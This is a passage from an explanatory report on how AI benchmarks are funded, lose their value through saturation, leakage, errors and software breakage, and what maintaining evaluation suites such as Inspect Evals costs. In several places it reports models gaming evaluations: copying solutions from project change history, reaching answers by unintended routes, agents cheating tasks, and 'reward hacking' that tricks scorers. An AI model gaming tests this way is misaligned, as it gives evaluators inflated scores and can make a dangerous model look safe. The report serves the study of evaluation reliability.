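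### What the money lets builders publish

| Source of money | What the builder receives | What the builder may or must publish | New applications in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's initiative | Varies; no total announced | No announced terms | Invited |
| AI Safety Fund | Research grants | Results public in the first round | No open call |
| Open Benchmarks Grants | Services and credits | Must release the work under an open licence | Open |
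| Laude's Slingshots | Cash, computing, engineers | Must release something people can use | Open all year |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners | Up to $1 million per project | Each funder may add terms | Closed |
| OpenAI's FrontierMath contract | Undisclosed sum | Scores freely; problems only with OpenAI's permission | No public call |

Some companies fund benchmarks without requiring secrecy. Snorkel AI lets grantees own what they build and requires them to release it. An older benchmark call from Meta AI, with awards of $15,000 to $55,000, had non-negotiable open-science terms. OpenAI's contract was more restrictive because OpenAI was buying a product, as the British government was when it commissioned private hacking exercises. Unlike the government, OpenAI sells models that are evaluated on the test it bought.

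Foundations leave builders more choice about what to keep private. Open Philanthropy suggested in 2023 that some teams might withhold their benchmarks, and in 2025 it required a hidden set of tasks. Snorkel AI's standard terms would make a hidden set difficult, because they apply to every dataset a team creates through the programme. A team would probably have to negotiate an exception or fund its hidden tasks from another source. Full publication at least gives all developers the same chance to train on the tasks, whereas the FrontierMath contract gave that chance only to OpenAI.

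## How funded benchmarks lose their value

A benchmark starts to lose value the day it comes out, no matter who funded it or how much of it the funder let the builders publish. This can happen in four ways, which are easy to confuse because most of them first show up as a strange score.

| What goes wrong | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best systems all score near the maximum | Harder tasks, or a new benchmark |
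| Leakage | A model can recite answers, or does much better on public tasks than on hidden ones | New or hidden tasks; blocking published answers during the test |
| Errors in tasks or scorers | Correct work fails, or wrong work passes | Correct or remove the faulty tasks and rescore the models |
| Software that stops running | An unchanged model's score moves, or a task fails before the agent has done anything | Fixed software versions, repairs, or a move to another framework |

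### Cybench reached its ceiling in 18 months

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) introduced a hacking benchmark on which the best agent at the time solved 17.5% of the tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks it attempted, and Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated, according to aiworld.eu.

That result allowed 30 attempts at each task, which makes it less impressive than it sounds. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

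1 − (1 − p)^k

Cybench can no longer show that Claude Mythos Preview is a much stronger hacker than the earlier Opus 4.6, because both scored 100% in Anthropic's single-attempt results. Opus 4.5, which came before them, scored 89%. High scores are even easier to reach when models get 30 attempts, since a model that succeeds at a task only one time in ten would still solve it within 30 attempts 96% of the time.

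Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints, so the first and latest scores come from slightly different tests. A model that solved all 35 and failed the other five would score 87.5% on the full benchmark. The difference in tests hardly matters, because the gap between the first and latest scores is so large.

Coefficient Giving judged that LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark, came close to saturation sooner. But that judgement rests on how models compare with human experts, which is a looser standard than the one for Cybench, because a test can still separate models that all outperform people. TheAgentCompany was still far from saturated in 2025, when the best agent finished 30.3% of its tasks.

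### How METR tried to stay ahead

METR has published an unusually detailed record of its attempts to stop a task suite from saturating. METR measures each model by its "time horizon". It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this only works if the suite has some tasks that the model can solve and some that it can't.

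In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scorer had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates tighter. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement didn't last. METR already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. On 8 May, a little over three months after the enlargement, it added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks run that long. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR could estimate only that an early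 version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours).

With so few informative tasks left, the choice of statistical method also affects the results. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

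A rough calculation shows why METR can't simply add a few longer tasks. If agents' time horizons double at a steady rate, raising the longest task length gains

extra time = doubling time × log₂(new length / old length)

METR's January data gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. For a benchmark to stay useful for another year at that rate, its longest tasks would have to become about 17 times as long, going from 16 hours to 275 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At the 131-day doubling time for models released since 2023, they would have to take 110 hours.

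Benchmarks with long tasks also need measurements of how long people take to complete them. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The human comparison is therefore least reliable for the tasks that matter most in testing the best models.

METR released a new version in November 2026, with more open-ended tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own account is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which suggests that METR does not consider the problem solved.

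### Why errors matter more as models improve

Errors are usually present from the first day, so it may seem odd to count them as a form of decay. But the damage they do grows. Suppose a share e of a benchmark's tasks is impossible because of faults, and a model solves a share s of the sound ones. Of all the tasks it fails, the share that it fails because of faults is

e / (1 − (1 − e) × s)

If a model fails the 10% of tasks that are faulty and solves 20% of the rest, the faults account for 12% of its failures, and hardly anyone would notice them. Once it solves 95% of the sound tasks, the faults account for 69% of its failures, so anyone studying those failures is mainly studying the benchmark builders' mistakes.

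OpenAI found roughly this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs selected from the original SWE-bench. It released the set in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to remove unfair tasks. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

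The most common fault was tests that required details missing from the instructions. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the original programmer wrote but which isn't in the instructions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another group of tasks, the tests checked features that the description had left out, often because the original change had fixed several problems at once.

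About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. If an agent could not pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left very little room to measure further progress. The real limit could be somewhat higher, because some of these tasks were extremely difficult rather than impossible, or lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

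### What a model can remember

A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the instructions. The model's reasoning included the idea that Django, the web framework used in the task, might have added such a setting around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes.

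To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 was given the correct solution and had up to 15 turns to elicit details of the task from the other model. A separate model judged the replies and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

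This is strong evidence that the tasks had leaked, but it does not show how many points each model gained from the leak. A model may recite an answer when prompted and still work out the solution during a test. OpenAI found, however, that models which had seen a problem were more likely to pass, and it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then had its own agents and engineers audit that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some of those points could be due to leaked answers, lucky guesses about hidden requirements,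 or tests lax enough to pass an incomplete fix.

A forum user who audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, reported the problem to the project and got no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark before OpenAI did. The company had found that some models were copying solutions from the projects' change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

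Copying during the test is easier to deal with than memorised answers, since the tester can cut off access to the source. Anthropic did this for BrowseComp, which asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. It found 11 cases in which Opus 4.6 had reached the answer in an unintended way. It then blocked the pages involved and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to Anthropic's revised report on the model.

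Some grant-funded benchmarks are prone to leaks because they take their tasks from public sources. CVE-Bench uses known security flaws in real web applications, and the public record of a flaw may describe how to exploit it. Cybench draws on hacking competitions, and contestants in such competitions commonly publish their solutions. These benchmarks get their construct validity from using real-life tasks, so a team that wants to avoid leaks has to write new tasks and accept that they may be less realistic.

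### Correcting FrontierMath

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The total rose after human review. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350.

The errors had made the models look worse than they were. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that every model scored higher on the corrected version, while the ranking stayed similar. The errors had therefore badly misled people who used FrontierMath to judge how close AI was to research mathematics, but not those who used it only to compare models. Coefficient Giving was among those misled, since its 2025 call cited FrontierMath scores as a sign of how fast models were improving.

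When Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, the best models had nearly solved it. On the day of the correction, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set, which left only five of its 41 private problems unsolved. systems-analysis.ru dates the completion of the original Tier 4 to 30 June 2025, less than a year before the correction.

Epoch AI later released another set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath Erdős, which it announced in *AI in math* on 1 September 2026. The set contains 68 significant problems that were still open in August. Once someone publishes a solution to a problem, it is no longer useful for testing later models.

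### When the software moves on

Software problems are less dramatic than leaks or errors, often affecting a few tasks at a time, and an outsider may never notice them. Some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail simply because the tester used a different operating system or version of Python. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI explains that it uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in the benchmark of that name, because it could not validate the other 16 on its own machines. A laboratory that ran all 500 on the same machines might record up to 16 failures unrelated to the model, which would lower its score by up to 3.2 percentage points.

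Developers usually prevent this by fixing the version of every program the benchmark uses. FrontierMath's instructions name eight Python libraries with exact version numbers. This is essential for CVE-Bench, because the agent is supposed to exploit a flaw in an old version of each application, and a routine update would remove that flaw. But old software becomes harder to install, and developers whose benchmark relies on a commercial model can't keep that model running. If Anthropic withdraws the version of Claude that plays the colleagues in TheAgentCompany, testers will have to choose a replacement, which may make the colleagues more helpful or less helpful.

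METR ran into several of these problems when it moved its suite from Vivaria, a program it had built in 2023, to UK AISI's Inspect. To see whether the move affected scores, it ran five models on its old tasks with both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Both differences were within the wide margins of error, but in a more sensitive task-by-task comparison, two of the five models did significantly better under Vivaria.

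METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others and the oldest ones would have needed major changes to the agent program. To draw a trend back to 2019, METR had to combine new scores with old ones. Later work cannot fill this kind of gap, so full records of each run are worth saving while the models are still available.

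Keeping a benchmark suite running takes constant attention. METR launches about 1,000 runs to test one model, which should take around a day. But it often has to restart because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and with the checks for cheating, the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes similar work by people who take over other teams' benchmarks. These maintainers try to get within 5% of the published results, and often have to investigate why they can't, because the original builders did not publish their exact settings.

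### The price of a useful month

A benchmark's useful life can be defined as the number of months from its release until it no longer separates the best systems. It may still be worth running after that. Cybench, for example, can show whether a small, downloadable model has caught up with the leading models of 2025, but it can no longer show how the best systems compare, which is what most funders were paying to learn.

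| Test | Start | End of useful life | Months | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 | Saturation |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 | Errors and leakage |
| METR's suite, with one enlargement | March 2025 | May 2026 | 14 | Saturation |

The end dates are the months in which a leading user gave up on the test or warned of its limits, so they are partly a matter of judgment. Dividing the total spending by the useful life gives the cost per useful month:

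cost per useful month = total spending / useful life

Stanford's grant for Cybench was $2,937,000, or about $163,000 for each month of the benchmark's 18-month useful life. If we count the benchmark as finished by November 2025, when Opus 4.5 scored 89%, its useful life falls to 15 months and the cost rises to about $196,000 a month. The bigger uncertainty is how much of the grant was spent on Cybench, because the same grant may also have paid for later work such as BountyBench. If only a quarter went to Cybench, the cost over 18 months was about $41,000 a month.

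The measure is more useful for deciding what to do next. A repair that costs R and adds m useful months costs R/m per month, which a funder can compare with the monthly cost of a new benchmark. Suppose a team could keep a benchmark useful for another four months by spending $100,000 on new tasks. At $25,000 a month, that would be cheaper than even the low estimate for Cybench. If the same tasks added only one month, the funder would do better to save the money for a successor.

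Open Philanthropy's first call offered grants of six months to two years, which may be long enough for benchmarks that last about a year and a half. FutureHouse still had 20 months of its grant left when it released LAB-Bench. If it had saved some money, a team that took nine months to build its benchmark, as TheAgentCompany's did, would have 15 months left for upkeep on a two-year grant but only three on a one-year grant.

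A benchmark also loses useful life while it is being built. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, agents' time horizons grow about eightfold in nine months. If a team spent nine months building a benchmark from tasks eight times as long as the best agents' time horizon, the best agents at publication would already be able to do about half of them.

### What upkeep can repair

Maintainers can fix errors and broken software without changing what a benchmark measures, and both jobs are getting easier. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro with AI agents that could run the tests and read the surrounding code. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks chose fault categories that overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and they were more likely than the agents to call a task broken. OpenAI still had five engineers review each of the 286 tasks its first filter had flagged, a total of 1,430 reviews.

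When a benchmark's answers leak, its maintainers can only partly repair the damage. A tester can block a web page that contains an answer, but can't remove the answer from a model that has already learned it, so the maintainers have to replace the task. If the benchmark has a reusable environment, such as TheAgentCompany's simulated office, they can write new tasks inside it and keep most of the original investment. They can keep much less if the benchmark is a set of separate puzzles.

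Adding new tasks helps with saturation only as long as harder versions of the same work exist. Cybench could add more difficult exercises, but capture-the-flag tasks in general may be nearing the limit of how hard they can get. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports signs of this and recommends environments with active defenders. Adding defenders changes the scoring, the software and the human comparison, so it amounts to building a new benchmark.

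AI has so far been much less help in designing new evaluations than in finding faults in old ones. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. If that continues, the cost of finding faults in old benchmarks will keep falling while new ones still depend on scarce human experts. A funder with a fixed budget would then benefit from having existing benchmarks checked early, while the best agents still fail most of the tasks and a corrected score would stay useful for months.

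## What upkeep costs: the case of Inspect Evals

Unusually detailed public figures are available on the cost of maintaining Inspect Evals, a free collection of evaluations written for Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework. In September 2025 the collection held more than 90 evaluations, among them Cybench, and its users included UK AISI, the American institute CAISI, METR and RAND. That month its maintainer, the London organisation Arcadia Impact, asked private donors for $50,000 and explained how much work the collection took, who did it and how far the money fell short.

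The collection began in May 2024 as a few examples for people learning to use Inspect. AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, launched it officially that November. AISI hoped it would help with the lack of shared standards among organisations that test models. Without the collection, someone who wants to run ten benchmarks has to get ten research groups' code working, and the groups may no longer maintain it. Testers also run familiar benchmarks to check their setup for a new model or to investigate a surprising result on another test. A saturated benchmark is still useful for both purposes, so it still needs upkeep.

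When evaluators share a collection, everyone who updates gets the maintainers' mistakes as well as their fixes. Michael Schmatz of AISI, in a statement that Arcadia Impact published with its bid, wrote that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. If the maintainers break a scorer, both governments could report the same wrong score. Abbas and colleagues, three of the maintainers, acknowledged this danger in their 2025 paper.

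### From research code to a working evaluation

Most of these evaluations started as code that a research team wrote for its own paper. Somebody has to adapt each one to run in Inspect, and Arcadia Impact organised volunteers to do part of this work. In a five-week cohort, one manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Each engineer first wrote a plan for the evaluation's scope, scoring and verification, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it. The engineers later checked each other's results in pairs. According to Abbas and colleagues, AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers, so the foundation did put some money into keeping benchmarks usable.

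Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, a guide for contributors, indicates how much checking a careful conversion takes. Contributors should compare the number of tasks with the number in the original paper, read some prompts and answers, and recompute a few scores by hand. They should also work out what an agent would score if it always submitted a blank answer. If that agent would score 10%, a real agent's 15% is much less impressive than it looks.

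The maintainers then read the records of test runs to check that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks. This is especially important for agents, which may fail every task because of one broken tool. They also compare a leading model's score with the published score and investigate any difference of more than 5%.

Contributors should run the whole evaluation for this comparison if they can, but the cost often limits them to $100 or to 10–20% of the data. On a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 20% is 400 questions, which is enough for a fairly good comparison. On Cybench's 40 tasks, it is eight. Suppose the published success rate is 50%, the new version is flawless, and the 5% means percentage points. To pass the check, the model has to solve exactly four of the eight tasks, and the chance of that is

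(8 choose 4) × 0.5^8 = 70/256 ≈ 27%

Correct work would fail the check nearly three times out of four. The sample can also miss faults. If two of the 40 tasks are broken, a random eight will miss both 64% of the time. When an agent completes none of its sample, contributors have to read the records for obvious faults, which uses less computing but takes skilled people's time.

The $100 limit is very low for the kind of benchmark that Open Philanthropy asked for in 2023. The best agent on TheAgentCompany cost more than $4 a task, so $100 would pay for fewer than 25 attempts. The foundation was willing to accept tasks that cost $1,000 to run, and $100 would pay for a tenth of one attempt at such a task.

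Repeating the tasks shows how much of a score is luck. Abbas and colleagues run a model ten times on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks, then look for a number of repeats, K, that makes

average variance within a task / K

much smaller than the variance between the tasks' average scores. If both variances are 0.1, for example, ten repeats bring the first figure down to 0.01, and further repeats gain little. Finding K this way takes 1,000 runs. At a cent per question that costs $10, but at $4 per run it costs $4,000.

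### How working evaluations break

An evaluation can pass all these checks and break a month later because somebody else changed a program it relies on. Some evaluations stopped working entirely when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released version 4.0.0 of one of its software libraries.

The usual remedy is to fix every program at one version, but this is harder when all the evaluations share one package, because one evaluation can need an old version of a library while another needs the new one. Some of these problems last a long time. In November 2026, one science evaluation did not run on the two newest supported versions of Python because the package installs a required library only on older versions, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), release notes from Generality Labs, the collection's present maintainer.

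Users also told Arcadia Impact about silent failures, which are harder to notice than crashes because the evaluation runs to the end but gives a wrong score. A badly configured tool makes the score too low, while "reward hacking", where an agent tricks the scorer instead of doing the task, makes it too high. A score that is too low is more worrying for a government testing a model's dangerous abilities before release, because it could make a dangerous model look safe.

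In June 2025, Arcadia Impact interviewed more than a dozen people who work on evaluations, and that September it received detailed comments from six AISI staff and two CAISI staff. Some users didn't trust the evaluations and rechecked them, so several organisations were paying for the same work. Users also found it hard to modify the evaluations without editing the source code, or to run hundreds of copies at once. Arcadia Impact said this was because the original authors had not built their benchmarks for uses such as pre-deployment testing, and had little incentive to spend time on checks.

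A copyright claim can make a benchmark's questions unavailable, which engineers can't fix by maintaining the code. The dataset for MATH, the competition problems from the 2022 forecasts, is no longer available, according to the Inspect Evals catalogue. The Art of Problem Solving, an American mathematics education company, had sent a copyright notice.

### Sixty-eight hours a week

Users send the maintainers bug reports and pull requests (proposed code changes). Because users had complained about slow replies, the team set itself deadlines of three days for its first response to a pull request and 24 hours for later ones. It would also respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. Prominent users sometimes also sent urgent requests that needed attention within about a day.

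From past data, Arcadia Impact calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of software engineering to meet these deadlines more than 80% of the time. It expected to have fewer than 45. The bid doesn't give the period for these figures, but it is almost certainly a week. The budget without donations allowed for 1.2 full-time staff, which at 37.5 hours per full-time job is 45 hours a week, or about 195 a month. The weekly hours listed for the six people on the proposed team also add up to between 109 and 133, about three full-time jobs.

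A gap of 23 hours a week comes to about 300 hours over three months. Not all of that would be unfinished work, because a team needs spare time to answer most messages within three days. But the calculation left out urgent requests and growth in demand, which would both widen the gap. The deadlines seem to have been achievable before the budget fell. One contributor, Anthony Duong, reported that the maintainers had reviewed five of his six pull requests within three business days. However, he wrote this in support of the bid, and six requests is a tiny sample.

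Arcadia Impact had worked on the collection under AISI contracts since January 2025 and valued its work up to September at about £110,000. It couldn't give an exact figure because the first contract included some separate work. Arcadia had also paid some contractors from its own budget, for example to build a model for estimating costs.

For September to November, it had asked AISI to raise its capacity from 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0. Instead, it expected to receive £53,000 and have its capacity cut to 1.2. It attributed this to budget constraints and a new requirement to include value added tax (VAT) in the price. At a rate of 20%, VAT makes up one-sixth of a fixed total.

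Arcadia Impact raised its $50,000 target on Manifund, a website where "regrantors" decide how to give away other donors' money. Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the work justified hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. For those three months, the donations covered about 40% of the budget for Inspect Evals, which two governments used to test AI models.

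Arcadia Impact said that without the donations it would have had to cut either managers or engineers, and that cutting engineers would have almost stopped reviews and bug fixes. It had an interest in making the shortfall sound serious, and the hours and costs are its own figures. But the users' complaints give some independent support to the claim that there was plenty of work to do.

### About £4,000 per evaluation

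The donations and the AISI contract together came to £90,000 for the quarter, which implies an exchange rate of about $1.35 to the pound. At that level of spending, a year of upkeep would cost

£90,000 × 4 = £360,000

£360,000 / 90 evaluations = £4,000 per evaluation

£360,000 × 1.35 = $486,000, or 1.9% of $25 million

Maintaining the whole collection for a year would therefore have cost a funder about 2% of what Open Philanthropy had spent on building benchmarks under its first call. The percentage only compares the size of two budgets, since most of the 90 evaluations did not come from the foundation's grants, and some of the benchmarks it funded may not be in the collection.

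Arcadia Impact had also managed on less than £360,000 a year, as the table shows. Each row divides the annual cost by 90 evaluations. The collection had just over 70 in July 2025, so the first row somewhat understates the cost per evaluation.

| Basis | Cost per year | Per evaluation | Share of $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work from January to August 2025 | £165,000 | £1,800 | 0.9% |
| AISI contract, September to November 2025 | £212,000 | £2,400 | 1.1% |
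| The same contract plus the donations | £360,000 | £4,000 | 1.9% |

The pay in the bid works out at £10,000 a month for each full-time job, including managers, which looks reasonable. For comparison, in Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, an independent programmer who works on the Inspect framework asked for another $10,000 (about £7,400) to cover the next month.

The staffing figures are harder to reconcile. At £10,000 a month, £53,000 would pay for almost 1.8 full-time staff for the quarter, but Arcadia Impact expected only 1.2. It may have counted only engineers in the 1.2 figure and all staff in the 3.0 figure. In that case, the donations increased staffing by less than the difference between the two figures.

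The £4,000 average also hides large differences between evaluations. Three full-time staff can spend an average of about 80 minutes a week on each of the 90 evaluations. A set of 273 questions about pronouns may need no attention for a year, while an agent benchmark with its own simulated computers can break in many more ways. Most of the evaluations run in half a gigabyte of memory, but some that use containers need up to 32 gigabytes. If 70 simple evaluations cost £1,000 a year each, the other 20 would cost £14,500 each. This split is only an illustration, because Arcadia Impact did not publish a breakdown, but £4,000 is probably too little for a typical agent benchmark.

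The team was still adding evaluations, so part of the £360,000 would have paid for new ones rather than upkeep. But the budget covered only staff, leaving out the cost of running models, the volunteers' unpaid time and the checks that users carried out themselves. The average is also low because the evaluations share a team and a framework. A university group with a single benchmark can't easily hire an engineer for 80 minutes a week, and whoever it finds will have to relearn the code each time something breaks.

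Arcadia Impact budgeted for converting, reviewing and repairing evaluations. The biggest omission is the cost of writing harder tasks to keep a benchmark informative once models have solved the old ones. Thorough audits would also cost extra. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro involved 1,430 reviews by engineers. If each review took half an hour, the labour would cost about £41,000 at Arcadia Impact's rates, equal to ten years of average upkeep for one evaluation.

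### The collection stops taking new code

The donations covered staff only until the end of November 2025. Arcadia Impact had hoped to use that time to work out a long-term funding plan. Jay Bailey, the project's technical lead, later wrote in a forum comment that Arcadia Impact was still maintaining the collection under contract to AISI, with remote contractors as developers. He added that a restructuring was under way and that he wasn't sure whether the team was hiring.

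By May 2026 the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, which together contain over 200 tests. AISI says it has more than 200 evaluations, apparently counting the individual tests. The maintainers concluded in *About the Register* that keeping so many evaluations reliable and compatible in one package was "not sustainable". On 8 May they stopped accepting code for new evaluations. The Helm project, which makes a tool for installing software on groups of servers, had earlier abandoned its single collection for similar reasons.

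Builders now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that adds it to a public register. Each entry points to one exact version of the code, which users download and install separately, so a change to one evaluation can't break another. Automatic checks confirm that the file is complete and the code is public. For new entries and major changes, the Inspect Evals maintainers also have Claude check that the evaluation looks runnable, matches its description and contains nothing malicious, such as code that steals passwords. A human maintainer can overrule Claude.

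These checks are much lighter than the old review. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* describes the earlier quality standards as a tool for self-review that the maintainers no longer enforce. They plan to show users how well each registered evaluation meets such standards. The lighter checks mean less work for the maintainers on each new evaluation, but much of that work now falls on the original builders, whose grants may have ended, and on users, who had already complained in 2025 about having to do their own checks. Pointing to a fixed version of the code prevents unwanted changes, but mistakes also remain until somebody corrects the code and updates the entry.

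Another team, Meridian Labs, maintains the Inspect versions of some prominent agent benchmarks. Generality Labs sends users looking for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro to Meridian's Inspect Harbor, a package that can run many benchmarks in a shared format. UK AISI's *Evals* lists evaluations from both collections in one index, so testers can find them without knowing who maintains each one.

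Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, took over Inspect Evals before the November 2026 release. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the page for an earlier release, already lists it as the maintainer. The nonprofit accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report faults and upload the records of the run. The restriction should reduce the time spent reviewing pull requests, which Arcadia Impact had named as a growing part of its workload, but the project also loses some free repairs from outsiders. A language model now does the first review of each proposed change, and contributors can expect a human review within a couple of days, roughly the speed that Arcadia Impact had aimed for.

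It is unclear who funds Generality Labs' work on the collection, how many people do it, or whether they include Arcadia Impact's former staff. The 2025 bid is therefore still the best basis for an estimate, but costs may have changed considerably since then. The maintainers now look after at least 120 evaluations, up from 90, but they spend less time on new ones and leave some of the reviewing to AI.

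## What public funding of open-source maintenance has shown

Inspect Evals ran short of money while two governments were using it. Open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change for free, has had the same problem for decades. Companies build products on it, but the people who maintain it are often volunteers. Since 2014, companies, governments and foundations have tried several ways of paying these maintainers, and the results are the closest thing to a track record for funding benchmark upkeep.

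### Heartbleed and the companies' response

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. More than half of the world's web servers relied on OpenSSL, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Dark Reading's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security*. *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed*, from the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, predicted that any new donations would dry up quickly without regular campaigning.

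Within weeks the Linux Foundation, an industry-funded nonprofit, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Funding reached $5.4 million by the end of May, as Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reports. The money could pay key developers to work full-time, and covered security audits, travel, and computers for testing. OpenSSL got an audit and two full-time developers.

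This helped OpenSSL, but the companies acted only after a disaster revealed which project needed support. In late 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a tool that programs use to record events, set off a similar scramble among businesses and governments. A handful of volunteers with unstable funding maintained Log4j, according to *Organizing Public Support for Open Digital Infrastructure* (Lührsen, Heimstädt and Gegenhuber, 2025).

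### Germany's maintenance contracts

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund started work in September 2022 and became part of a new Sovereign Tech Agency in November 2024. Its budget grew from about €2.55 million in 2022 to €19.5 million in 2024. It had invested €37.3 million by May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Germany launches program to bring open source maintainers into standards bodies*.

The fund buys work under public procurement law instead of giving grants. Staff and maintainers agree on milestones, and the fund pays as the maintainers complete them. Contracts start at €50,000, typically range from €200,000 to €1 million, and last from six months to two years or more. Individuals, companies and nonprofits can apply. The fund looks for widely used software that matters to society and lacks support. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) describes a contract under which the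 maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, dealt with 122 known bugs.

The agency can also fund a project again. In December 2026 the FreeBSD Foundation, which supports an open-source operating system, announced a further €464,160 from the agency (Dickison, 2026, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*). But each new round of funding requires a new contract, and this one pays for improvements for business users rather than general upkeep.

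### What the contracts changed

Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, tried to estimate what would have happened without the money. She took four of the oldest funded projects, which keep their code in 12 repositories, and matched them with 62 unfunded repositories that other software relied on to a similar degree. A statistical model then learned how the two groups had moved together before the contracts and predicted how the funded repositories would have developed without them. The gap between actual and predicted activity is the estimated effect, δ. Because the model uses logarithms, the percentage change is

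(e^δ − 1) × 100

For commits, which are individual changes to the code, δ was 0.891, which corresponds to an increase of 144%. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if funding made no difference. The percentages in the last three rows come from applying the same formula to her published figures.

| Measure | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
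| Accepted code changes | +175% | 0.04 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Newly proposed code changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

Domenech Burin's results are too uncertain to show that funding left closed issues, contributors and releases unchanged. Help Net Security's *What public money does to open-source projects* (2026) concludes that all three "stayed flat", and Domenech Burin similarly infers that funding leads existing developers to do more work without attracting new ones. Closed issues rose by almost as much as proposed changes, but the results varied too much for her to rule out chance. The p-value for contributors implies a 95% range from roughly half as many people to twice as many. Releases may even have fallen, perhaps because larger jobs take longer to finish.

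The increases are more convincing, though twelve repositories are a small sample, and more commits don't necessarily mean better software. The contracts also had different aims, since curl's was for bugs and the one for Python's package index was mostly for new features. Domenech Burin acknowledges that projects the agency had shortlisted but couldn't afford would have made a better comparison. She couldn't use them because they hadn't consented to research.

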